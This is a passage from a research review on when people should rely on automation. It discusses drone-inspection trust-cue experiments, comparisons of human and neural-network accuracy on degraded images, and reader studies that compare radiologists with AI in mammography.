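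The software got 88% right in good weather and 50% in the storm, so the assumed order held in both conditions. The five-point lead in good weather is less certain than the reported significance test suggests. The test's 47 degrees of freedom imply 48 observations, but only 16 people did the task in good weather, and repeated results from the same person aren't independent.

In the main experiment, 70 new participants inspected 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight. Half the conditions started in good weather and half in the storm. The program now also detected under-trust, by marking checkpoints where someone chose Manual although P_man < P_auto. It gave the same written message for over-trust and under-trust. The time limit was 20 minutes and participants took nine on average, but their score still depended partly on speed.

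| Order of weather | Cue | Manual choices, checkpoints 1–8 | Checkpoints 9–16 | Checkpoints 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

With cues, people changed their choices significantly every time the weather changed. Without cues, those who started in good weather hardly reacted to the storm, as in the first experiment. This time, a tight deadline can't explain it. Those who started in the storm didn't change their choices significantly when the weather cleared, but they did when the second storm arrived. Okamura and Yamada think these people had learned from 16 inspections how the weather affected the software. If so, a cue is most useful the first time conditions change.

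The cues' effect on performance is harder to establish. Among people who started in good weather, d' fell significantly in the storm without cues, from 1.67 to 1.02. With cues, it fell from 1.46 to 1.29, which was not significant. Okamura and Yamada conclude that cues made performance better and more robust, but a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another don't show that the groups differ. During the storm, the groups' d' differed by 0.27, slightly less than two standard errors. Okamura's thesis, which reports the same experiment, gives storm values of 1.12 and 1.25, which differ by less than one standard error.

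The d' figures also don't match how often people chose to inspect by hand. Since the software was close to guessing in the storm, people who inspected more by hand should have had a higher d'. But among the groups without cues, the one that started in good weather had a d' of 1.02 with 28% manual choices, while the one that started in the storm had a d' of 0.53 with 46% manual choices. Eight checkpoints per condition are probably too few to measure sensitivity well. The evidence that cues change people's choices is much stronger than the evidence that they improve the results.

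### Steering a drone

The third experiment, which Okamura describes in the thesis, required continuous decisions, like those of a driver or pilot, instead of separate inspections. Participants kept a drone on a 10-kilometre course about ten metres wide. An autopilot flew the drone, but participants could take over the steering with the arrow keys. If they pressed nothing for 1.5 seconds, the autopilot resumed steering. The course repeated the same 3.3-kilometre stretch three times, first in good weather, then in a storm, and then in good weather again.

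Every 0.12 seconds, the program recorded who was steering. It treated a participant as relying on the autopilot if the autopilot had been steering for more than half of the last 12 seconds. It then applied the second inequality as before. To check that inequality, Okamura had 20 other people fly the whole course by hand.

| | Good weather | Storm | Good weather again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's success rate | 93% | 69% | 91% |
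| Manual success rate | 79% | 80% | 81% |
| Manual steering without cues | 67% | 69% | 57% |
| Manual steering with cues | 51% | 74% | 48% |

The manual success rate looks unaffected by the storm, but practice may have hidden some of the effect, because these people had already flown the same stretch once before the storm.

The main experiment analysed 32 of 36 recruits, leaving out four who strayed far from the course. This time, participants mostly trusted the autopilot too little. Those without cues steered by hand for two-thirds of the first stretch, although the indicator showed that the autopilot was highly reliable. In a questionnaire, 40% of participants said they had taken over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. Okamura infers that the drone's behaviour affected trust more than the indicator did. Among participants given cues, manual steering rose significantly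 in the storm and fell significantly afterwards.

Participants with cues flew an average of 2.39 metres from the centre line, compared with 3.51 metres for those without. The 20 people who flew by hand averaged 3.06 metres, and the autopilot alone averaged 2.72. The group with cues therefore did better than both manual flight and the autopilot alone, and the group without cues did worse than both. This is the pattern expected if participants with cues switched well between manual flight and the autopilot and those without cues switched badly. However, the differences among the groups were not significant overall, and the difference between the groups with and without cues narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

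The baseline in this experiment is an average, so it hides differences between people. In the storm, people beat the autopilot by 11 points on average, but the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 22 points among people. If their success rates followed a bell curve, about three in ten would have flown worse than the autopilot, and the program would have warned them against relying on a system that was better than they were.

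### Continuous information about the system's confidence

A continuous display was more successful in an earlier experiment with professionals. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A decision aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

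The two findings are compatible. McGuirl and Sarter compared updated information with a single overall figure, while Okamura and Yamada compared a display alone with a display plus a warning. The pilots were also experts, and they could see whether their response to the ice was working. The drone inspectors were members of the public, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots reported always rejecting the aid's advice when its confidence was low, even though the advice was sometimes correct. Whether this was a good policy depends on how often the pilots would have been right without the aid, which the pilots' display didn't show.

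In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students chose between uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, with advice from an automated system that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more of its advice, both wrong and correct, and took longer to decide. Overall, the confidence information brought no benefit. A 2026 review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found that confidence signals support appropriate reliance when they match the system's real accuracy, and tend to cause over-reliance or damage trust when they don't.

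Some newer warning systems don't account for the person's ability. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks that estimates the user's trust from their ratings and how often they accept its answers. A second estimate, of the chatbot's trustworthiness, comes from an observer's notes. The program reports over-trust when the first estimate exceeds the second by more than a set threshold. It may therefore warn a user who is right to rely on the chatbot because they would do worse alone. Lee and See's definition of overtrust has the same problem.

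### Obtaining P_man outside the laboratory

In all three drone experiments, the designers controlled P_auto and chose conditions in which they expected to know whether the human or the automation was better. The experiments therefore test how people respond to a warning when the comparison behind it is right on average, not whether a program can make that comparison. Okamura and Yamada leave a general model of P_man outside the scope of their work, but they propose three ways to estimate P_man.

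The first is to calculate it from the features of the task and the environment. Okamura's thesis describes this as the top-down approach, which Okamura prefers where the necessary knowledge exists. Okamura and Yamada cite the studies of degraded images as a possible basis, but a designer who knows who copes better with a storm still doesn't know at what level of fog the two success rates cross. The drone experiments avoided that question by switching directly from weather in which the software was clearly reliable to weather in which it was close to guessing.

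The second is to collect data in trial runs, which is practical because users often practise with a system before using it for real work. The number of trials needed depends on how close the operator's and the software's success rates are. If the operator's true rate is 79% and the software's is known to be 50%, about eight manual inspections are enough to make the gap twice its standard error. If the rates are 83% and 88%, it takes about 225. A short practice session can therefore show who should inspect in a severe storm, but not who should inspect near the crossover point. It also covers only the weather that occurs during practice, and the operator may improve afterwards.

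The third proposal is to estimate P_man in real time, from data gathered while the person and the system work together. This could track an individual's fatigue or growing skill, which the first two methods can miss. But the estimate requires a record of which manual answers were right, and Okamura and Yamada point out that an inspection drone has no access to the correct answer during the inspection. The program also gets no new data on the manual performance of an operator who always chooses Auto, and that operator is the one most likely to need a warning about over-trust.

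## People and machines tested on the same degraded images

To calculate P_man from the weather, as Okamura and Yamada suggest, a designer needs to know how fast human accuracy falls as an image gets worse. Vision researchers measure this by showing the same degraded images to people and to neural networks, the programs behind most machine vision. People clearly did better in the first results, on which Okamura and Yamada based their assumption about storms. Newer networks do much better than the early ones and now beat people on several kinds of degraded image.

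### Measuring a human accuracy curve

Researchers start with clear, labelled photographs and add one kind of distortion, such as blur or noise, in graded amounts. No participant sees two versions of the same photograph, because someone who had seen the clear version might recognise the degraded one from memory. In the procedure that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2018, which several later studies follow, an image appears for 200 milliseconds, a noise pattern replaces it, and the participant chooses one of 16 categories, such as dog, boat or chair. The short exposure and the noise pattern limit feedback from later to earlier stages of human vision, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Because participants have to choose, they can't raise their scores by skipping hard images. Guessing gets one answer in 16 right, so accuracy levels off at about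 6% instead of zero when images are too degraded to recognise.

Researchers also need a scale for the amount of distortion. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure called visual change, calculated from the clear and distorted versions of an image with a formula based on human vision. It runs from 0, where the image looks as good as the original, to 1, where the distortion has destroyed all the visual information. The settings of the image-editing software make a poor scale because extra brightness hides detail in a bright photograph and reveals it in a dark one.

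Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 answers on distorted images from 7,718 online participants, covering 14 kinds of distortion. For each kind, they plotted accuracy against visual change and fitted a smooth curve that can only fall. Human accuracy declined slowly up to a turning point, then much faster. The curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, and so were those for five kinds of blur. A designer could therefore measure human accuracy with one kind of noise and reuse the result for the others. But the networks responded differently to kinds of noise that look alike to people, so P_auto needs a separate test for each.

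With few data, it is easier to assume an S-shaped curve than to fit a flexible one. Suppose people judge 200 road images at each of five fog levels. Half the images show a pothole, so guessing gets 50% right. A suitable curve is:

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = a − b × fog level

The score s falls in a straight line as the fog thickens, which makes the fit simple:

1. Remove the guessing from each measured accuracy by doubling it and subtracting 1. An accuracy of 91% gives g = 0.82.
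2. Convert g into a score with s = ln(g / (1 − g)), which gives 1.52.
3. Fit a straight line through the five scores by least squares.

For the invented results below, the line is s = 4.92 − 1.10 × fog level. Suppose the same procedure gives s = 7.00 − 1.90 × fog level for the software.

| Fog level | People, measured | Score s | People, fitted | Software, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 2.75 | 96.9% | 98.0% |
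| 3 | 91% | 1.52 | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 83% | 0.66 | 81.4% | 67.7% |
| 5 | 67% | −0.66 | 67.9% | 53.8% |
| 6 | 58% | −1.66 | 57.9% | 50.6% |

Both curves have the same top and bottom, so they cross where the two lines cross. Setting the lines equal gives 2.08 = 0.80 × fog level, so the crossover is at level 2.6, where people and the machine both get about 94% right. If people were one percentage point better or worse than the fitted curve, the crossover would move to level 2.2 or 2.8. An error of that size is likely, since 200 answers give a standard error of about one point at level 2 and two points at level 3. People lead by 14 points at level 4, so errors of this size would not change which performer is more accurate there.

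### How people lost much of their lead

Dodge and Karam, and Geirhos and colleagues (2018), found that people handled degraded images far better than the networks of the time. The 2018 data include about 83,000 human answers on 12 kinds of distortion, such as low contrast, blur, noise and rotation, according to *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026). The 2018 study compared people with GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19, all trained on ordinary photographs.

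Networks of the same generation could already beat people on very noisy images if they had trained on noisy images. For *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) made four noisy versions of 1,200 photographs, with noise settings of 80, 95, 110 and 125. They scrambled the positions of the fine and coarse patterns that make up each picture, which leaves faint outlines at the higher settings. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) reused the answers of the 145 participants and compared them with five networks that had made one training pass through the noisy images. People were more accurate than the networks at the lowest noise setting, 80, but most of the networks were more accurate than people at the highest, 125. This crossover is the reverse of the one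 in the drone experiments.

Shen and colleagues found a similar crossover with a different kind of noise. None of their 21 networks matched human accuracy over the whole range of visual change, but the best three were more accurate than people on the noisiest images, where visual change exceeded 0.85. People's advantage over the networks was largest on blurred images.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that such tests have become too easy for networks that learn from huge collections of web images, because those collections already contain blurred, noisy and foggy pictures. They designed six artificial distortions that are rare on the web:

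- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- Geometric Shapes covers the image with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.

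Li and colleagues set five levels for each distortion so that, at the hardest level, either people or a mid-sized network would have to guess.

Nineteen students with normal or corrected vision took part, after the researchers excluded a twentieth who reported extreme tiredness. They sat in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest, saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to choose one of 16 categories. They could earn a bonus for high scores. Each student judged 600 images, 300 for each of two distortions, so only about six people saw any one distortion. The table compares the students with two of the 58 networks, the older ResNet-50 and EVA-02, a large vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to the others. The figures are averages over the five levels.

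| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 28.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 18.8% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 20.8% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 23.4% | 93.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 21.2% | 76.4% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 40.6% |

EVA-02 beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. On Glitched images it was half a point behind the best person, well within the margin of error. General-purpose AI models were less consistent. GPT-4o beat the average person on four distortions but not on Mosaic or Glitched images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on only three. Their developers have since replaced both with stronger models.

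Some of the networks' success may not carry over to other tasks. At the highest occlusion levels, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that networks then use the remaining background, since a patch of water makes a boat more likely. Background would be less useful for detecting potholes, because a patch of road does not indicate whether the road has one.

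### Handing poor images to the person

The early results supported letting the software judge clear images and handing poor ones to a person. This rule still works on LAION-C for a system like ResNet-50, where handing the images to the average student would raise accuracy by 13 to 50 percentage points, depending on the distortion. Doing the same with a system like EVA-02 would lower accuracy on every distortion, by 3 to 42 points.

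The rule fails because it leaves out human performance, P_man. EVA-02 got only 41% of the Stickers images right, which would be alarming in an inspection system, but the average person got 29%. When both do so badly, a designer should consider having the drone take another picture instead of choosing between the person and the model.

Averages over several levels can also hide a crossover. EVA-02 was better than the best person on Vertical Lines overall, but at the strongest level the best person beat every network. Handing over to a person at that level alone could make sense if the operator were as good as that person. With the noisy photographs from Steyvers and colleagues, it would be better to give the clearer images to the person and the noisiest to the network. The designer therefore needs performance curves for the particular system and kind of degradation.

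Those curves can go out of date because training can quickly change a network's performance. Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on about 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy on the Vertical Lines distortion rose from 51% to 94% overall, and from 19% to 90% at the strongest level. Shen and colleagues needed only about 12,000 training images to raise ResNet-50's average accuracy on one kind of blur from 47% to 65%. A software update can therefore move or remove the crossover point even though the operators haven't changed.

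Some researchers still describe people as more robust than machines. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, list poor handling of degraded images among the main differences between AI and human vision. They attribute it partly to networks usually training on sharp pictures from the start, whereas a baby's sight is blurred and low in contrast at first. They trained networks on images that gradually became sharper, more colourful and higher in contrast, and report that this made the networks more resistant to distortion and more reliant on shape than on texture.

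Lu and colleagues' results disagree with LAION-C less than they seem to, because the comparison depends largely on which networks researchers choose. ResNet-50, which Lu's team used for its main experiments, averaged 20% on LAION-C, against 47% for people and 67% for EVA-02. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), too, the two best networks did better than people, who got 86% of the test images right, while ResNet-152 and VGG-19 did worse.

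### The range of change that people tolerate

A regulator may want a requirement that every vision system has to meet, whoever would otherwise do the task. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose one. If a change to an image is too small to affect people's accuracy, it should not reduce the system's accuracy either. They call the changes that people can cope with the human-tolerated range, and estimate and use it as follows:

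1. For each of eight distortions, they made 1,000 pairs of clear and distorted images. About 2,000 online participants saw images for 200 milliseconds and answered whether each showed a car. Five people judged every image.
2. They sorted the pairs by visual change, smoothed the accuracies and found the point at which human accuracy fell significantly below its level on clear images. This point is the upper limit of the range.
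3. They generated new distorted images within the range and ran a network on these and on the clear originals. The network passes if they can be 95% confident that its accuracy is no lower on the distorted images.

The most visual change people tolerated was 0.91 for random noise and 0.84 for frost, but only 0.48 for shifts in colour. When Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on random subsets containing 60% of the images, the curves stayed much the same. But when they used a collection of tiny, low-resolution pictures, the limit for frost fell to 0.61. A designer who changes to a camera with a very different resolution would therefore need new human data.

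A second version of the requirement compares a network's answer on a distorted image with its answer on the clear one. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it is practical for a drone operator with thousands of unlabelled photographs. However, a network can meet the requirement by giving the same wrong answer to both images.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Within the range of degradation that people tolerated, networks for the tiny pictures lost between 0.8 and 8 percentage points of accuracy, while those for full-size photographs lost about half a point at most. ResNet-50 got 99.53% of the clear photographs right and 99.08% of the noisy ones, and the standard error of the difference was 0.61 points. With that error, a network would have to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on clear ones to pass. ResNet-50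 could improve on its clear-image accuracy by less than half a point, so its failure mostly reflects the imprecision of the test.

The range of image degradation that people appear to tolerate depends on how much data the researchers collect. With fewer participants, a real fall in human accuracy is harder to detect, so people seem to tolerate more degradation than they do, and the requirement on the machine becomes stricter. An engineer could avoid this by fixing an acceptable loss of accuracy in advance, such as two percentage points, and finding the level of degradation at which human accuracy falls by that amount.

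The requirement also doesn't show whether a system outperforms people, because it compares a network with its own performance on clear images. If people get 95% right throughout, a network that gets 80% in every condition passes, while one that falls from 99% to 97% in frost fails. For choosing between a person and a system, the human-tolerated range is more useful as a guide to where human performance stays roughly constant. One figure for P_man may be enough within that range, but outside it the designer needs the curve of P_man across conditions.

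Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, recorded how 75 vision models responded to 2.5 million degraded images. They found that quality measures based on human vision predicted the models' performance poorly. Their own measure, trained on the models' responses, did better but still had trouble with subtle distortions and with damage to the background. A handover trigger based on visual change, or a similar measure of how good an image looks to people, may therefore track P_man fairly well but miss the point at which P_auto collapses.

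### Different errors at the same difficulty

Light blur and strong noise may be equally hard for people, or one may be far harder. To compare them, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use human accuracy itself as the scale. They convert each participant's accuracy p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculate:

difficulty score = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on clear images) / standard deviation on clear images

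Suppose people's mean log-odds of a correct answer are 3.0 on clear images (95% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the mean falls to 1.0 in fog (73% accuracy), the difficulty score is −4. Any other distortion with a score of −4 is about as hard for people.

Xu and colleagues scored 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Each combination had only four participants, so some individual scores are probably unreliable. The scores divided the combinations into four groups: roughly as easy as clear images, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people could only guess. The networks were typically more accurate than people on the easiest images, but people were often more accurate under strong blur. This agrees with Shen and colleagues, who found a large human lead for blur.

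They then checked whether people and networks fail on the same images. Their main metric, error consistency, measures how much two observers agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If two observers each get 80% right and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images. If they instead agree on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5.

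People generally shared more errors with each other than with the networks. On moderately hard images, the errors of older convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local features, were more human-like than those of vision transformers, but on very hard images they were less so. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, made the most consistently human-like errors. So a system that fails on the same images as its operator in light fog may fail on different ones in thick fog.

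Combining people's and networks' answers can be useful because they judge images differently. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between people's and networks' assessments of the same noisy images, compared with about 0.7 between two people's. When Yáñez and colleagues combined the answers statistically, adding a person improved every team of one or two networks, even at the noise level where most networks were better than people. A strict handover, in which only the better performer judges each image, loses this improvement.

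People and networks also tend to make different kinds of error. For each pair of categories, Caglar and colleagues compared how often people and networks mistook the first for the second with how often they made the reverse mistake. People had small imbalances in 71% of the pairs. Networks had imbalances in only 54%, but these were more than three times as large, because a network's wrong answers tend to fall into a few categories. In road inspection, a network that tends to answer "clean road" in fog would produce mostly misses, while a person with the same accuracy might produce a mixture of misses and false alarms. The designer therefore needs separate curves for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

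### From test images to real weather

Designers can use these experiments to decide which conditions to investigate, but not to set the fog level at which a particular inspector should take over. Real fog, for instance, hides distant objects more than near ones, while the fog in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of degraded images, doesn't depend on distance.

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, simulated fog more realistically. They estimated the distance to every point in 1,000 photographs and applied the standard physical formula, in which the share of an object's original contrast that remains is:

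share remaining = e^(−3.912 × distance / visibility)

Fauzan and Surya asked five small vision-language models to identify an object in each photograph. The models' accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of about 12 to 16 metres, where visibility is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. The five fog levels of ImageNet-C corresponded to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres and lowered the models' accuracy by less than five percentage points. These visibilities depend on the accuracy of the estimated distances.

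The small loss may not carry over to driving, because a typical scene in the photographs was only about 14 metres away. At that distance, fog with a visibility of 55 metres leaves 37% of the contrast, but for a pedestrian 50 metres away it leaves only 3%. Fog that hardly affects a test on nearby objects could therefore prevent both a camera and a driver from seeing a pedestrian on a fast road. Fauzan and Surya tested only models, so finding a crossover would require showing the same images to people.

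They also found that a model's stated confidence is no substitute for measuring its accuracy as conditions change. At a visibility of two metres, four of the five models did no better than chance, but they still assigned their chosen answers an average probability of between 68% and 84%. Offering the models the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" worked better, because they chose it more often as their accuracy fell.

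Real weather also combines distortions. A storm can bring darkness, streaks of rain and drops on the lens at once, and performance on each alone doesn't determine performance on the mixture. LAION-C may be a particularly poor guide to performance in real weather, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that were unlikely to appear in networks' training data. Web images probably include plenty of fog and rain, so networks trained on them may do better in real weather than LAION-C suggests.

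Viewing conditions can bias the comparison against people. Someone who sees an image for 200 milliseconds can't look twice at a suspicious shadow, as an inspector with 15 seconds can. The 2.5 seconds in LAION-C are closer to the three seconds participants had in the first drone experiment. A driver watches a moving scene in which objects get nearer and clearer, so both the driver and the car's software have several chances to recognise them.

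The participants were students or online workers with little or no practice on the distortions. Li and colleagues used different distortions in the warm-up so that the students couldn't learn the test distortions in advance. This is a fair test of how people handle the unexpected, but a pilot or an experienced road inspector has seen years of bad weather. The comparison on the noisy photographs was less even, because only the networks had trained on the noise. Training might improve people's accuracy much less than it improved the network's on LAION-C, but the accuracy of people without practice is probably too low a baseline for professionals.

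Finally, most of these curves are averages over many people. Participants in the study by Shen and colleagues judged about nine distorted images each, which is enough for a precise average over thousands of people but almost useless for estimating any one person's accuracy. In LAION-C, each student judged 60 images per level of each distortion, so a student's accuracy at a single level can have a standard error of more than six percentage points. The best student on each distortion scored between 6 and 12 points above the average. Some of this gap is luck, since the best of six equally able people would score about three points above the average by chance.

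An average curve can have a shape that matches no individual's curve. Suppose one inspector gets 95% right up to fog level 2 and 55% beyond it, while another stays at 95% until level 5. At levels 3 and 4 their average is 75%. If the software gets 80% right at those levels, a designer who relies on the average will give it the task. Accuracy will then rise by 25 points where the software replaces the first inspector, but fall by 15 points where it replaces the second.

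## Tests of professionals and the choice of a human baseline

Professionals also differ in performance, sometimes by more than the gap between people and a machine. The human baseline may be the average practitioner, the best one, a panel, or the person who would do the job, and this choice can determine the result of the comparison. Medicine has the most evidence on this because researchers have been giving the same scans to doctors and AI for years.

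### Choosing the reference human

Suppose an AI and five clinicians read the same 200 scans. The AI gets 86% right, and the clinicians get 92%, 88%, 84%, 80% and 71%. The clinician who scored 71% is a junior doctor who covers the nights. The majority vote of the five clinicians is right on 93% of the scans.

| Reference human | Share correct | Better performer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 83% | AI |
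| Best of the five | 92% | Person |
| Panel of all five | 93% | People |
| Doctor on duty tonight | 71% | AI |

A hospital deciding who should read tonight's scans needs to compare the AI with the night doctor, and on that comparison the AI should read them. A regulator deciding whether AI may replace all the readers needs the readers' average score, weighted by how many scans each one reads. If the night doctor reads 40% of the scans and the others read 15% each, the weighted average is 80%, while the unweighted average is 83%. The panel is the right comparison only where a panel would otherwise read the scan. The best clinician's score shows what a trained person can achieve, but one clinician can't read every scan.

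*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a 2025 study, compared an AI with three radiologists on X-rays of children who might have a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. The AI raised false alarms on 18.3% of the children without the condition, and the radiologists averaged 22.9%. But the radiologists' individual rates were 11.0%, 12.8% and 45%, so the average describes none of them well. Two of them had lower rates than the AI, though the differences weren't statistically significant. The AI had a much larger advantage in finding the condition, detecting 81.7% of cases against the radiologists' average of 49.7%.

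Specialist training also changes the baseline. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, describes a Korean study in which an AI, five breast specialists and five general radiologists read 200 mammograms. The study scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would score 0.5. The AI scored 0.915, the specialists 0.813 and the general radiologists 0.684, so the AI's lead over the general radiologists was more than twice its lead over the specialists.

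Individuals can vary even more. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008) summarises a study of 123 American radiologists who found between 27% and 100% of the cancers in the mammograms they read. Each read about 290 mammograms on average, only some of which showed cancer, so chance probably explains part of the spread.

In British breast screening, the normal human baseline is a small panel. Two readers judge each mammogram, and arbitration settles disagreements (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 2026). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) therefore compared Google's AI with the first reader, the second reader and the final decision, using 115,973 past mammograms. The AI found significantly more cancers than each of the three.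 Its false-alarm rate was no more than five percentage points higher than theirs, a margin the researchers had set in advance.

Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", which is not the same as d', and report "specificity", which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. A summary by the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency, gives figures that convert to hit rates of 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the first reader, and false-alarm rates of 5.7% and 4.8%. The AI's d' is therefore 1.68 and the reader's 1.51, so the AI's higher hit rate did not come only from recalling women more readily. Both hit rates are low because the study included cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up, some of which may not have been visible on the original mammogram.

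Per 1,000 women, the AI found about 1.8 more cancers than the first reader and led to about nine more unnecessary recalls. By the expected-cost rule, the AI is the better reader if missing one cancer is worse than about five unnecessary recalls.

### How a reader study works

Most comparisons of this kind use far fewer scans and recruit readers specifically for the study. Two older mammogram experiments illustrate this method, called a reader study.

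1. **Collect scans with known answers.** Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, used scans from 30 women whose cancer a tissue examination had confirmed, and from 170 women who remained free of cancer for two years.
2. **Recruit readers and hide the answers from them.** Molins and colleagues recruited 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms and seven readers who didn't.
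3. **Show everyone the same scans.** In *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), seven radiologists saw 122 examinations in the same random order, without the women's medical histories or earlier scans.
4. **Record a decision for each scan.** The radiologists said whether they would recall the woman for more tests. They then saw the AI's marks and could change their minds, which gave a second score for the person and the AI together.
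5. **Run the AI on the same scans** and calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates for everyone.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) shows that the AI's criterion for recalling a woman also affects the result. At the developer's threshold, the AI found 88.7% of the breasts with cancer and the average reader found 87.5%, which is no real difference. When the researchers lowered the threshold until the AI's false-alarm rate matched the readers', the AI found 92.1%, a lead that was just short of statistical significance. When they also required both to mark the right spot, the AI led by 90.9% to 83.2%, which was significant. Without that requirement, a reader or an AI gets credit for finding a cancer even if the recall was because of a harmless shadow elsewhere in the breast.

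The choice of cases can also favour one side. In *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, 90 of the 122 examinations came from women whose cancer a radiologist had missed at the time. Such a set is useful for testing whether an AI can catch what people overlook, but it would be an unfair measure of how well people detect ordinary cancers.

### Why a test can misstate everyday performance

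Researchers include extra cancers in test sets because a realistic set would take too long to read. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (2026) reports that readers in Norway's screening programme find cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 examinations, and that another 1.8 cancers per 1,000 are diagnosed before the next round. At that rate, each reader would have to judge about 3,750 examinations to see 30 cancers.

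Making cancer more common in a test than in the clinic changes the reader's task. A reader might have a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In a test where 15% of the women have cancer, as in the one by Molins and colleagues, six in ten of the women this reader recalls will have it. At the Norwegian rate, only about one in 16 will. A reader who knows that the set contains many cancers may therefore recall women more readily than in the clinic. Readers could also be less careful in a test because a mistake harms no patient, or more careful because they know that somebody will score their answers.

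*The "laboratory" effect* (2008), by Gur and colleagues, compared radiologists' decisions in the clinic with their decisions on the same mammograms in an experiment. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had themselves read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. The set contained more cancers than usual. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they also differed less from one another there (p < 0.01).

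Software gives the same answer to the same image in the laboratory and in the clinic, so a laboratory comparison may make an AI look better against people than it would in practice. Some of the difference between the readers' laboratory and clinical scores could come from how the cases were selected. Cancers are easier to collect if somebody found them in the clinic, and a set with too many of those would raise the clinical score. A study of nine people also can't provide a correction that a designer could apply to other readers or tasks.

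Where radiologists take a test may matter little. *Radiologist Self-training*, a 2022 study, compared 325 readings of standard test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant difference overall, though the radiologists weren't randomly assigned to a location. Both groups knew they were taking a test, so the testing itself could still produce a laboratory effect.

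A trial with real patients avoids the problem. In Sweden's MASAI trial, two radiologists read some women's mammograms in the standard way, and other women's mammograms were read with AI support. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers and standard reading found 73.8%. Standard reading is a realistic human baseline, but the trial didn't measure P_auto because the AI never worked alone.

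### Breast density and scan quality

Dense breast tissue looks much like a tumour on an X-ray, so it can hide one, much as fog hides objects. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* (2025) cites earlier research in which mammography found 85.7% of cancers in the least dense breasts but only 61.0% in the densest.

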